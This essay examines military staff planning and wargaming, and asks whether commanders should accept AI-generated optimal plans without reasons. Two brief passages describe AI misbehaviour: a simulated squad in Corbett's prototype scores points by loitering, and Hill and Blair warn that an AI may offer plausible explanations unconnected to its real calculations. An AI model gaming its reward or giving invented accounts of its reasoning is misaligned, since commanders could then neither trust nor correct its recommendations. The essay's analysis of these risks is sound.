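Staffs seem to neglect wargaming most. In *War-Gaming* (Protection, 2025), Captain Aleksandrs Schuler, then an instructor at an Army school, calls it the least understood step of the MDMP and reports that the Army seldom practises it. Mid-career officers can study wargaming only as an elective, and that course covers educational games instead of ways to test a plan. Staffs therefore invent their own rules and hope that a member has wargamed before.

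A tactics instructor at the Army's staff college made a similar complaint in Small Wars Journal. After 17 years of teaching, the instructor still saw students and colleagues struggle with four of the eight parts of a wargame, especially outside conventional battle. When students wargamed a brigade securing a supply route, they picked events such as a roadside bomb, which a small unit handles by drill. They worked out times and fuel but seldom found a decision that the brigade commander would have to make. One group did better by first listing five events that would force such a decision. In the exercise that followed, the group met some of those events and many it had not foreseen. The instructor judged it better prepared than any previous group.

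Neither writer counted how many staffs wargame badly, and both wanted the Army to teach wargaming more. Schuler concedes that units may be analysing their plans well enough for their commanders, even if the analysis is flawed, and has seen little demand from senior leaders for anything better.

The Mission Command Training Program tests division and corps staffs in simulated campaigns called Warfighter Exercises. *FY 25 Mission Command Training Program* (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, 2026) reports five of these exercises in the 2025 fiscal year. The U.S. Army's January 2026 paper on division planning describes what the program's observers typically see. Before the fighting starts, a division gathers its staff for a full planning effort. Once the fighting starts, a small planning cell takes over, and its plans tend to go straight from course-of-action development to targeting (choosing what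 to strike and with what) without being wargamed.

The observers largely blame the timetable. The planners usually get one meeting a day with the rest of the staff, and divisions try to develop and analyse a COA in that same meeting. This fails because a staff cannot test an unfinished plan. The planners then often hand over their work by leaving files in a shared folder, so the officers who must refine the plan have no chance to ask why it was designed that way. If the brigade had planned like this, it would have set out for the bridge with Third Battalion assigned to two places at once.

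Staffs made related mistakes in earlier exercises. The U.S. Army's *FY 23 Mission Command Training in Large-Scale Combat Operation, Key Observations* (2024) describes an exercise in which planners drew no boundary between two divisions that could have advanced into each other from opposite directions. It also reports that staffs assigned too few people to plan the next phase of a battle, and that those planners could not give the commander the information needed for a good decision. The Center for Army Lessons Learned later added that staffs often develop and brief COAs without consulting their sergeants, who might notice that a plan is unrealistic.

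### Throwaway plans

A staff can also follow every step and still defeat the purpose of the comparison, as when it adds the throwaways Brender described to the one COA its commander has directed. A former officer describes the same habit in *RPD*, a memoir published by ShadowBox Training, the psychologist Gary Klein's company. By unwritten rule, the staff presented its preferred COA as the middle option, in what the officer calls "a kabuki dance". Once, the battalion commander picked the wild option instead, reasoning that it would surprise the enemy, and the battalion did poorly in that day's exercise.

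A throwaway option does more harm than admitting that the staff has only one plan, because a colonel who sees a single plan at least knows that nobody has compared it with anything. Suppose the officers who favoured North had replaced South with a daylight assault up the same road as North. North would have won on every criterion, and the colonel would never have learned that another route could save two companies but take four hours longer.

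Brender argues that real alternatives are useful even when rejected, although commanders who already know what they want may think they waste the staff's time. A rejected COA that could have worked can become a branch, or a deception plan that the enemy finds believable, but an unworkable one would serve neither purpose. For a deception, the brigade might send a few engineers to clear the forest tracks noisily at dusk so that the enemy expects an attack from that side.

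Doctrine does not always require alternatives. American and NATO commanders can direct their staffs to develop a single COA when time is short. However, in *The Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, Ross, Klein, Thunholm and colleagues (2004) noted that the American doctrine of the time treated this as a last resort. If more time became available, the staff was supposed to go back and complete the steps it had skipped.

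### What commanders learn from their staffs

In *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 Army paper, Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues wrote that commanders "frequently leave a meeting" without the knowledge to make decisions. They drew on observers' reports from several Warfighter Exercises and gave no count. They were describing staff meetings in general, many of them held in the middle of a battle, so the paper is only indirect evidence about the decision briefing. *The Machine Staff* (2026), an article by Richards and Arrington on AI in military headquarters, restates the finding slightly differently, saying that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need.

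Villanueva and colleagues blame poor running estimates. Staff officers report the percentage of combat power left or the quantity of a supply without working out what it means for the operation. Junior officers may not know enough about the operation to do so, and some commanders cannot or will not specify what they need to know. Villanueva and colleagues want staffs to begin with conclusions, recommendations and risks. They compare the staff's work to the sum 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, in which the commander needs the 9. But they add that staff officers must be able to show their work when asked, so that others can verify it.

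This advice is compatible with justification as long as its second half is also followed. A supply officer who opens with "South, because it keeps two more companies" saves the colonel time and can still produce the casualty estimates. "North is optimal" gives a conclusion without the figures that support it. The staffs in the exercises made the opposite mistake, giving the commander separate figures without drawing a conclusion from them.

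### Choosing without comparing

Klein doubts the trainers' assumption that staffs would plan better if they followed the steps. In the 1980s he began studying how people decide when lives are at stake, starting with firefighters. The first fire chief he interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions," according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025).

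Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco published the results in *Rapid Decisionmaking on the Fireground* (1986). They interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents, and examined 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At more than 80 per cent of these points, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what to do. They found signs that the commander had compared two or more options side by side at fewer than 12 per cent of the points.

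Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, calls this recognition-primed decision making. A commander who finds a situation familiar knows at once which goals are realistic, which details matter, what to expect next and which action usually works. If something unexpected happens, the commander reassesses the situation. Otherwise the commander imagines carrying out the action, adjusts it if it nearly works, and considers another only if it fails, so the commander takes the first workable option even if a better one exists.

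A colonel who had taken several bridges might reach the repaired version of North without considering South. The colonel thinks of a fast march by road, imagines the enemy reserve arriving at the crossroads, sees that somebody must stop it, and puts a battalion in the wood.

Klein (2008) recalls that other researchers independently found that people did not generate and compare options. But such studies often depend on people's memory of their own thinking, and a fire commander might easily forget an option he considered for two seconds. The 1986 figures also cannot show whether commanders would have chosen better by comparing options.

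In *A Recognitional Planning Model* (1999), Schmitt and Klein drew mainly on studies of American command posts, from battalions to corps, and concluded that staffs usually ignored the formal method unless someone was checking. Planners thought of a rough COA while they were still working out the mission, and considered another only if the first seemed unlikely to work. Schmitt and Klein never saw a staff eliminate a COA because of a wargame. The staff had already rejected the bad ones by then, and the wargame served mostly as a rehearsal.

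They proposed a method that follows these habits. The commander comes up with one COA early, and the staff works out the details and wargames it against several enemy COAs. If it holds up, it becomes the plan, and the staff doesn't compare it with alternatives. The commander takes the lead because an earlier study by Klein, Schmitt and others found that commanders produced better options than their staffs in a fraction of the time. A critique from NDU Press (2018) similarly complains that in the official process, staffs prepare briefings for almost every step that a fully involved commander would not need.

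Schmitt and Klein's method depends on the first idea usually being good. Ross and colleagues cite a study in which skilled chess players tended to think of a good move first, and another in which handball players who dropped their first idea for a later one did worse. But these players have made similar choices thousands of times and seen the results within minutes or hours, while a colonel may attack a defended bridge once in a career. Thunholm made this objection in *Beslutsprocesser i tidskritiska tillämpningar* (2001), a Swedish presentation on decisions under time pressure, and added that the method did nothing to counter groupthink and treated what officers do as what they ought to do.

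Inexperience is also the main argument for keeping the official process. *The 7-Step Model*, an American monograph from 2004, points out that the Army expects to fight unfamiliar enemies and promotes officers into jobs they have never done. It recommends teaching junior leaders the seven steps and also adopting the recognitional method. Marr (2001), in another Army monograph, argues that commanders need to plan analytically beforehand for their intuitive decisions in battle to succeed, and that the MDMP helps counteract the biases everyone has.

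### Thunholm's experiments

Peter Thunholm was a lieutenant colonel in the Swedish Army. He says in the Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the Armed Forces* (2021) that he became a researcher because he could not apply the planning methods he had learned. His *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (2000) describes how Swedish officers were trained to work out at least two enemy options and three detailed COAs of their own, then judge the three by set criteria. He thought this took too long and left too little time for understanding the situation.

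In his alternative, Planning Under Time-pressure, the planner answers three questions in turn. The planner answers "What must we accomplish?" by studying the mission and drawing the situation that should exist at the end. The planner answers "How can we do it?" by assessing the situation, sketching some possible COAs and defining the criteria for success. The planner answers "How shall we do it?" by developing one sketch into a full plan, wargaming it, fixing it and deciding. The method allows for alternatives in outline, although people often call it a one-COA method. It omits developing three full plans and scoring them against one another.

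*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarises two experiments that compared the model with the traditional Swedish planning method. Officers reached decisions significantly faster with the new method in both. Their plans were equally good on average in the first experiment and better with the new method in the second. They also felt less time pressure and more confidence in their decisions with the new method, which they rated 5.1 for realistic conditions, against 2.7 for the traditional one.

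Thunholm reported in 2001 that the method could probably save more than a quarter of planning time. Ross and colleagues put the gain at about 20 per cent for groups planning at division level, and found those groups' plans somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation.

These experiments are better tests than the interviews with firefighters because they compare two methods directly. But Thunholm was testing a method he had invented, and his summary does not give the number of participants, so a reader cannot tell how large a difference in quality the first experiment could have missed. It is also unclear how to measure a plan's quality without fighting the battle. In 2000, Thunholm found no agreement on what makes a military decision good and chose six criteria using his own judgement, including speed and originality. An experiment that scored plans for robustness against a surprise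 might give a different result.

The experiments also measured the plans and the time they took, but did not measure how well a commander could have explained why one plan was better than another. A staff might find an equally good plan without developing South, yet be unable to tell the division what disadvantages North has.

The findings on timing fit the official process least well. According to Thunholm, 90 per cent of officers settled on a COA earlier than the method prescribed. In his 2001 figures, only 2 to 9 per cent said they had decided at the prescribed moment, and 15 to 50 per cent had decided while still analysing the situation. People with a "rational" style waited longest to decide.

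Thunholm did not regard this as a fault. He listed the lack of a traceability requirement among his method's advantages, meaning that nobody has to trace the decision step by step back to the facts. He had argued earlier that people can take account of complicated patterns without knowing it, so an officer's preference may be legitimate even if the officer cannot derive it from anything. This view conflicts directly with the purpose of the Army's table of facts, implications and actions, which is to let others follow the staff's reasoning.

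By 2004, Sweden's defence college taught only Thunholm's method for tactical planning. Wallin, in *Rethinking military planning* (2024), reports that Swedish forces now use it mostly at lower tactical levels. Small units have less time and simpler plans to coordinate, so the method should work best at roughly these levels.

### The charge of rationalisation

Together these findings support an objection to asking a planning program for reasons:

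1. Officers usually choose a COA before they compare the alternatives.
2. The staff therefore fills in the matrix and writes the briefing to defend a choice that somebody has already made, which is rationalisation.
3. Armies accept such plans and send people into battle on them.
4. It is a double standard to demand more of a machine than of people who do the same job.

The conclusion is that a colonel who would have accepted North from the staff should accept it from the program.

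The first premise is probably true of when most officers first commit to a plan, though they may still change their minds. The second follows less easily than it seems, because others can check the march times for North even if the operations officer chose the plan before calculating them. Such checks can expose false reasons, but they are much less likely to expose a rigged comparison. If the officer also picked a hopeless alternative, or adjusted the weights until North won, the matrix could be worthless even if every figure in it were correct. The charge of rationalisation therefore holds when the alternatives are throwaway plans, but an early choice is not enough to establish it.

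The second premise also overlooks the testing that an experienced commander does before any matrix exists. The colonel who imagined the enemy reserve at the crossroads found a real flaw in North and repaired it. One person's imagination is a weak test, since the same mind supplies both the plan and the enemy, but a staff can bring it into the open. When the Army tried the recognitional method at Fort Leavenworth in 2003, Ross and colleagues gave an improvised brigade staff two tools for this. In a "PreMortem", the staff looked for critical flaws in the commander's plan early on. In a "commander's interview", staff officers and subordinate commanders could question the thinking behind it. The staff insisted on a PreMortem in every round of planning and kept moving it earlier. (They also estimated that the method took at least 30 per cent less time than the MDMP, although some thought it tempted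 them to rush mission analysis.)

Such a test can show that North would probably work, but not that it is better than South. Schmitt and Klein would use the time to test North against more enemy COAs. With the same two turns of wargaming, the brigade could have tried North against a reserve that drove south and one that stayed in its town. The colonel would have understood North better but would not have learned that South might save two companies. Whether an hour is better used on South or on more enemy COAs depends on how likely the colonel is to prefer South after learning this. This colonel still chose North, but the division commander might have chosen South.

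Armies do act on poorly supported plans, often because they have no time to do better, but that does not make the practice their standard. The Army's trainers list skipped wargames among the faults to correct. A commander who decides by intuition has the authority to take the risk and must answer for it, whereas a staff officer or a program only recommends.

The fourth premise seems right. Being able to question a staff officer helps the colonel only if the officer has an answer, and Villanueva and colleagues describe many who have figures but no conclusions. An officer who recommends North and cannot say why has given the colonel no more than the program did. Likewise, if a program can produce the march times, state its assumptions and show how North fares against the enemy's likely replies, the colonel has no good reason to trust that work less than the same work from a captain.

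The objection succeeds against treating the seven steps as proof that a plan is justified, since a staff can complete all of them and still give the commander a sham comparison. Thunholm's results also weaken the case for requiring staffs always to develop several full COAs, because one well-tested plan may be as good and ready sooner. But even the commander in Klein's model, who compares no options, expects certain things to happen and reconsiders when they do not, which a colonel cannot do if given only the recommendation "North is optimal."

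## Why an optimal plan is not enough by itself

A plan is optimal when no other available plan scores higher, and the score depends on four inputs. An objective function defines what counts as good, and how much. A model of combat predicts what happens when units move and fight, and a model of the enemy predicts how the other side will act. The fourth input is a body of information about the present, such as where every unit is and what condition the roads are in. If any of these changes, a different plan may come out best, even though the program has made no error of calculation. (A program that has searched only some of the possible plans can claim only to have found the best of those.)

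Someone has to choose the objective function, and the choice can matter a great deal. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016, maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin of victory. Simpson writes in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that AlphaGo would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a crushing one. The margin matters little in Go, but it matters to a colonel who wants the brigade to be able to repel a counterattack after taking a bridge.

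Even a simple goal is hard to turn into a score. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a West Point prototype that generates COAs for small units. In its trials, a simulated squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of the same size in a mock village. The squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, 0.45 for each enemy killed and 0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy. An attempt could last 5,000 decisions, so a squad that moved closer at every one would earn 10 points without firing a shot, against 9.5 for killing all ten enemies. A step away lost only 0.0008 points, so the squad could gain points even by walking back and forth. In the three highest-scoring of the five training runs, it killed nobody. Corbett thinks the program settled too early on routes that were only locally good, but the scoring would also have rewarded loitering.

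The model of combat matters just as much. Soldiers in Corbett's simulator cannot take cover in buildings or call for artillery, so the best attack there might be a poor one against defenders who can. Simpson describes simulated dogfights that an AI pilot won 5–0, often by firing head-on, a manoeuvre so dangerous that human pilots may not practise it. Nobody dies in a simulated crash, so whether such attacks are optimal depends on how heavily the scoring penalises crashes.

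### Plans and policies

Many planning programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, collects rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The program learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. A state describes the situation, for example by giving the time and the position of every unit. A plan, by contrast, lays out what to do if events go roughly as expected.

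Corbett sets out the usual mathematics. At each step the program observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward *r* and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The optimal policy has the highest expected value of

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the next reward, *r*₁ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Corbett set it at 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions away counts for 37 per cent of its face value and one 1,000 decisions away for almost nothing. Whoever picks *γ* is deciding how much the position at noon should matter to a choice made at midnight.

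The staff's decision point and branch for Third Battalion are a small piece of a policy. With ten possible positions for each of the three battalions and the enemy reserve, and twelve half-hour periods, a full policy would need 120,000 entries, far too many to read. A program is therefore likely to show the colonel only the opening moves or the expected sequence, and leave out the moves it would recommend if events went differently.

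A policy also covers only the situations its designers gave it a way to represent. *IFPV* (2026), a paper on generating and checking operational plans, notes that reinforcement-learning methods typically rely on predefined states, actions and rewards. Corbett's squad observes only its own coordinates and those of its objective. A policy with only those inputs would give the same order whether a bridge on the route was standing or demolished.

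### The argument

The case against accepting a bare optimal plan, meaning one delivered without alternatives, assumptions or reasons, has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A plan is optimal only relative to an objective function, a model of combat, a model of the enemy and a body of information.
2. The commander answers for whether these suit the real mission, and may know things that they leave out.
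3. A bare plan does not reveal what they were.
4. The commander therefore cannot tell from the plan whether it is the best one for the real mission.
5. Subordinates cannot tell either, so when the plan breaks down they do not know which parts of it to keep.

The first premise follows from the meaning of "optimal". The third is true of the plan itself, but a commander may know the inputs from elsewhere. If the colonel had set the program's weights and the intelligence officer had entered the estimate of the enemy, they would learn a good deal more from the answer "North". The argument is strongest against a program when people who knew nothing about this river chose its settings in advance.

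Simpson disputes the second premise. He argues that once an army has authorised a system, responsibility for its reliability rests mainly with the people who approved and regulate it. On his view, a commander who uses it as directed is not to blame if its plan fails and gets no credit if it succeeds. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues instead that institutions create any gap in accountability by their own choices. It warns that confidence scores and official procedures can become a "moral car wash" for leaders who want to avoid responsibility for the violence they order.

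Simpson's view is persuasive for the model of combat. If the program contains a wrong figure for the armour of an enemy tank, the people who tested the program should have found the error, because no colonel could be expected to find it in an afternoon. But the testers could not have decided how many hours a company is worth at this bridge, or known what First Battalion's commander said about the forest tracks, so the colonel is still responsible for those parts of the problem.

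### What "North" conceals

Suppose success means taking the bridge before noon with at least eight companies fit to fight, and the program maximises the probability of success. The table gives invented figures for each plan's probability of success against each enemy reply, then its average across those replies for three different probabilities that the reserve drives south.

| Plan | Reserve stays in town | Reserve drives south | Average at 20% | Average at 33⅓% | Average at 40% |
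|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 30% | 70% | 63⅓% | 60% |
| South | 65% | 60% | 64% | 63⅓% | 63% |

If *p* is the chance that the reserve drives south, North's chance of success is 80 − 50*p* per cent and South's is 65 − 5*p* per cent. The two are equal when 45*p* = 15, or *p* = 1/3. North is better if *p* is lower than that, and South is better if it is higher.

The program will report "North" whether it puts the chance that the reserve will move at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. The colonel would want to know which, because modest new evidence could overturn a recommendation based on the 20 per cent estimate. Suppose scouts see fuel trucks entering the town, and the intelligence officer thinks this is three times as likely if the reserve is about to move. The odds of a move then rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43 per cent, and South becomes the better plan. Starting from 2 per cent,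 the same report would raise the chance only to about 6 per cent, and North would still be better by a wide margin.

The threshold depends on the objective function. When the staff calculated points from companies, hours and simplicity, North led until the chance of a move reached 60 per cent. If the intelligence officer's "below half" means 45 per cent, those points favour North, but the chance of success favours South. Both calculations are correct, so the colonel has to decide which one measures what the division needs.

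The recommendation can depend entirely on how the program models the enemy. In the table, the brigade's chances fall under either plan if the enemy reserve drives south. If the program models the enemy as caring only about the bridge, it will predict that the reserve comes every time and will recommend South. The 20 per cent makes sense only if the enemy commander also has a reason to stay, such as orders to hold the town. A colonel who knew that the enemy had just abandoned the town hall and burned its files would doubt that the commander had such a reason, but could not know that the recommendation of North depended on it.

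North's lead also depends on a decision that nobody has made yet. Suppose its 30 per cent chance against the dangerous reply comes entirely from Third Battalion reaching the crossroads in time. If the colonel receives only "North" and never plans that move, the 30 per cent falls to zero, and North's average drops from 70 to 64 per cent, level with South. The program's calculation may have assumed a later step in its policy that the brigade never saw.

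### Whether a good record is enough

A colonel might accept a program's recommendation of "North" without reasons if the program had been right often enough. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) makes a similar argument about weapons, that soldiers need to predict when an autonomous system will work and when it will not, and that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair it. He compares such systems to animals in combat roles. A handler can rely on a dog without knowing how it detects explosives.

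The record would have to be longer than most people expect. If a program fails 10 per cent of the time, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 5.2 per cent for 28 trials and 4.7 per cent for 29. Ruling out a failure rate of 10 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence therefore takes 29 trials without a failure, or 46 trials if there is one failure. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent or more takes 299 trials without a failure. The brigade program's imagined record of nine good answers in ten exercises is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 40 per cent.

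The trials must also be independent and representative. Twenty-nine exercises on the same ground, against the same opposing team, may test one situation 29 times. Simpson accepts that training with a system reduces the need to take it on trust, but he notes that the real enemy appears only in war and changes its methods during it. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026) adds that predictive tools are vulnerable to deception and unable to foresee rare surprises. An enemy who learned that the program tended to choose fast marches by road could hide a reserve beside a road. After an update, the program's old record could also be a poor guide to its performance.

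With plans, it is not even clear what counts as a failure. Pfaff (2026) observes in *From Reliability to Fit* that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may rest on spurious correlations. On the odds above, a perfect program would recommend North, and that plan would still lose three battles in ten. The chance of it winning 29 such battles in a row would be about one in 31,000.

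The colonel needs to know whether the program picks the better plan, but nobody sees the battle that would have followed from the other one. Using results alone to distinguish a plan with a 70 per cent chance of success from one with a 64 per cent chance would take roughly 960 battles with each, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A simulator could run that many, but its results would depend on the same models of combat and the enemy that the colonel wanted to check.

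The argument for requiring reasons is much weaker when a task recurs often and its results appear quickly. Pfaff's example is a program that identifies tanks in images, since operators can compare its answers with the sensor data and retrain it when it is wrong. Similarly, a program that picked routes for twelve supply convoys a day could build up the 299 successes needed to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate in 25 days. A supply officer could then reasonably follow its routes without asking why, unless the enemy began to mine the roads.

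A program's track record can also justify accepting part of its plan. If the program has predicted march times accurately on hundreds of ordinary road moves, the brigade staff can accept its arrival time for North and spend the afternoon on the enemy reserve. But Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

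### Plans that may defy explanation

In 1863 Ulysses S. Grant left his supply lines and marched his army between two enemy forces to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles*, an essay in the online magazine War on the Rocks, that advanced AI will put commanders in Sherman's position. They expect AI to find strategies that people would miss, and they think the more original a strategy is, the less a commander will understand it at first.

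They also see a practical limit to explainability. The calculations behind a recommendation may not translate into terms people can follow, and nobody can verify a translation during a battle. An AI might instead offer a plausible story with no connection to its real calculations, which they compare to a parent's account of Santa Claus. A commander who believed the story would become more confident without learning how the AI reached its recommendation.

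The warning about invented explanations is right, but it mostly concerns how a program reached its answer. The staff can check many of the reasons for a plan without knowing how the program produced it.

AlphaGo's most famous move suggests that people can sometimes find reasons for a plan they would never have thought of. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37 in the second game against Lee, and it baffled expert commentators. Yet Fan Hui, a professional player who was judging the match, later explained that the move made all the earlier stones work together. The example is only moderately reassuring, because he had hindsight, which the colonel will not have at four o'clock.

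Vicksburg is weaker evidence than it looks, because one success does not show how often plans like Grant's fail. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, suggests that Grant may have been gambling under political pressure, and notes that neither he nor Sherman had an independent way to judge the odds. Grant also had the authority to take that risk, and Sherman knew him well enough to trust him with it.

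Some good plans may still be hard to check, perhaps because their advantage comes from thousands of small interactions. Simpson argues that a commander has a moral duty to adopt the machine's plan anyway if the army knows it will do better. A patient may refuse an unexplained treatment and accept a worse chance of recovery, because the risk is the patient's own. But soldiers on operations must go where their commander sends them, so in Simpson's view the commander has no right to give up a better chance of success, or to accept more casualties, for the sake of an explanation.

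That seems correct. If North really has a 70 per cent chance of success and South 64, a colonel who picks South only because nobody can explain North gives up six successes in every hundred battles. But Simpson's duty applies only when the army knows that the plan is better. Without reasons that the staff can check, that knowledge would have to come from a record, which is difficult to collect, or from some other test.

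Hill and Blair propose giving the same problem to several separately developed AIs. The commander would see a recommendation only if the AIs agreed, and people would investigate any disagreement. Artillery units use a similar check when they calculate firing data independently and fire only if the answers match. If three programs each choose the worse of two plans 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will choose it in one case in a thousand.

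The three programs' errors may well not be independent. If half of each program's errors come from a shared source, such as the same faulty map, all three will fail together at least 5 per cent of the time, fifty times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call a related danger "algorithmic monoculture". They fear that shared models will erode the diversity of thought that lets people notice what the models miss.

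Agreement among the programs also cannot test an input they all share. If three excellent programs used an objective function that counted only hours, all three would recommend North, and the colonel still wouldn't know how many companies that plan would take. If two recommended North and one recommended South, an officer would have to choose between them and would need to know the assumptions behind each recommendation, which Hill and Blair hoped commanders could do without.

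### When there is no time

A side that stops to question its AI systems may lose to one that does not. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders slowed down to question an AI system's logic. White describes an even faster arrangement, "Predict-Act", in which an algorithm forecasts an event and acts as soon as its confidence passes a set threshold.

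Some decisions do have to be that fast. Simpson imagines a weapon that must hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the shots. He doubts that the operator is responsible for any of them, since nobody could judge a target in five thousandths of a second. People can still justify the rules under which the weapon fires, but they have to do it beforehand. White similarly recommends that commanders set the confidence thresholds, stress-test the algorithms and install automatic circuit-breakers before the fighting starts, when a staff has time to argue about what those limits should be.

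The brigade has time for a justification. Its program answered at one o'clock, the colonel decides at four, and the column leaves at midnight. Corbett assumes that even squads and platoons can wait up to six hours for a simulation. A shortage of time is a good argument for a short justification. If a program chose North by comparing chances of success, it already has the four percentages in the table, and an officer can read them in a few seconds.

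If the program had answered at 3:55, the colonel might have had to choose with only its recommendation and a rough idea of South. Following it could then be a reasonable gamble, particularly if the program had done well in exercises. The staff could keep checking the program's assumptions for the next eight hours and recommend a change before the column left.

### Judging the system by its fit

Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (Army War College, August 2026) seeks a better justification for a machine's recommendation than past performance, without requiring a full explanation. It uses a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle, has a right answer that more data can help to find, while a mystery, such as what the enemy commander intends, may never have an answer that anyone can confirm. Pfaff thinks a record of accuracy is suitable for puzzles,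 although it can mislead even with those. In one well-known case, a program seemed able to tell huskies from wolves but was detecting snow in the background.

For mysteries, Pfaff would judge how well the whole arrangement of people, programs and procedures fits its environment, and compares this to the way living things fit theirs. Human senses, for example, miss most of the electromagnetic spectrum and are sometimes wrong, but they work well enough for people to survive.

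Pfaff proposes thirteen measures of fit in three groups. The first group covers how the system represents the battlefield, including whether it gives the right level of detail and shows where its information is uncertain. The second covers its hypotheses, which should explain the evidence better than competing hypotheses do and agree with what the staff already knows. The third covers the resulting decisions and whether the system learns from feedback, considers alternatives and reconsiders its goals. A staff would score the system on each cycle of planning and action and track how the scores changed.

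Pfaff does not think staffs need "total explainability". They already rely on tools whose workings they do not understand, because someone has calibrated the tools and other people check the results. This is compatible with the argument against bare plans, which several of the measures support. A program that returned only "North" would score badly on showing uncertainty and considering alternatives, even if its calculations were sound.

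However, fit is a property of the system, and a system that fits well can still produce a bad plan. Pfaff writes in the shorter article that predators need to catch only enough of their prey to survive. That standard is sensible for a predator, which can hunt again after a failure, but the brigade may have only one attempt at the bridge.

The feedback also has a problem that Pfaff raised about records. The monograph acknowledges that nobody can fully assess a decision until after its execution, and even then a good result may have come from a bad plan. Some of the scores would also be subjective, because a hypothesis's value as a guide to action depends on how much risk the commander will accept. Pfaff proposes the measures but reports no trial of them.

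They could still help the brigade decide how much weight to give the program. A staff that had scored it through a dozen exercises might know, for example, that it tended to underestimate how often enemy reserves moved. The staff would then have to ask what chance the program had given of the reserves moving this time, because the tendency would matter a great deal if the figure was 20 per cent but very little if it was 2.

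## What a machine recommendation has to supply

A program cannot report the probability it assigned to a move by the enemy reserve unless its designers made it output more than the name of a plan. The table lists eight things the brigade's program would have to supply along with "North". For each one, it gives the planning product the item serves and a check an officer could make before four o'clock.

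| What the program must output | Planning product it serves | How the staff can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The assumptions and data behind the plan, with the source and age of each | Running estimates and the list of assumptions | Compare the important entries with the latest reports |
| At least one alternative that differs in a way the commander cares about | The set of screened COAs | Look for a choice that every listed plan shares |
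| The enemy replies it tried, with the result against each | Enemy COAs and the wargame record | Have the intelligence officer propose a missing reply |
| Results on each evaluation criterion, in hours, companies and so on | Decision matrix | Recalculate one or two figures by hand |
| The changes that would reverse the choice | Sensitivity test and information requirements | Change one input and run the program again |
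| The decisions and branches that the plan relies on | Decision support matrix | Add up the warning and travel times |
| The main risks and who bears them | Risks in the decision briefing | Ask the people who would bear them |
| The limits of the search, and any disagreement | Disagreements in the decision briefing | Repeat the search and compare it with the staff's own estimates |

The program can supply all of this without showing how its search works. Engineers have produced most of these items separately since the 1990s, though none of the programs below produced all eight.

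### Assumptions and data

Around 2000, American officers tried out the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), which turns a sketch of a plan into a schedule of up to 500 tasks. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) lists what an officer has to enter first: the units on both sides with their positions and strengths, the routes they can use, the main tasks, and the time limits that connect the tasks. For many of these entries, the officer can keep the program's default value.

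The program should mark each important input as observed, assumed or default. Defaults save time, but once the program has used one, nobody can tell it from a fact unless it is labeled. If the brigade's program had given the enemy reserve a default strength, the colonel would want to know that the figure did not come from a count of its tanks. With the inputs marked, the intelligence officer can check the three or four that affect the choice most.

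*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a system that follows the doctrinal steps from reading the higher headquarters' order to choosing a COA. On its map, solid lines mark enemy units that someone has observed, and dashed lines mark units whose positions the program has inferred from terrain and enemy doctrine. A colonel could see at a glance whether the armoured reserve had been sighted or its position inferred. The paper reports no experiments with the design.

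### Alternatives that really differ

A program that searches for the highest score tends to return several versions of the same idea, because a small change to the best plan often lowers its score only slightly. *FOX-GA* (Hayes and Schlabach, 1998) describes an early program that avoids this. FOX-GA plans a brigade attack with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. Each plan is a string of 36 ones and zeros that records, for example, which battalions advance along which avenue and how the brigade will use its reserve. About 45 billion of these strings are valid plans. The program starts with random strings, pairs them, swaps parts within each pair to make two new strings, occasionally changes a digit, wargames the resulting plans and keeps the best.

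FOX-GA keeps two plans from each group of two parents and two children. The first is the fittest of the four. To preserve variety, the second is the fittest plan that arranges the battalions differently from the first across the avenues of approach. Hayes and Schlabach chose battalion arrangement as the criterion because planners regard plans that differ in this way as different. The officer receives 10 to 20 plans and picks three to five to develop further.

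Hayes and Schlabach compared FOX-GA with a simpler search that started from random plans and improved them step by step. The simpler search returned plans with 45 different arrangements and FOX-GA returned plans with 23, but FOX-GA found better plans within any given arrangement. They preferred the smaller, better set, though a staff that feared it had overlooked a route might reasonably prefer the wider one. They had not yet run a detailed trial with users, so it is unclear whether officers make better choices with FOX-GA.

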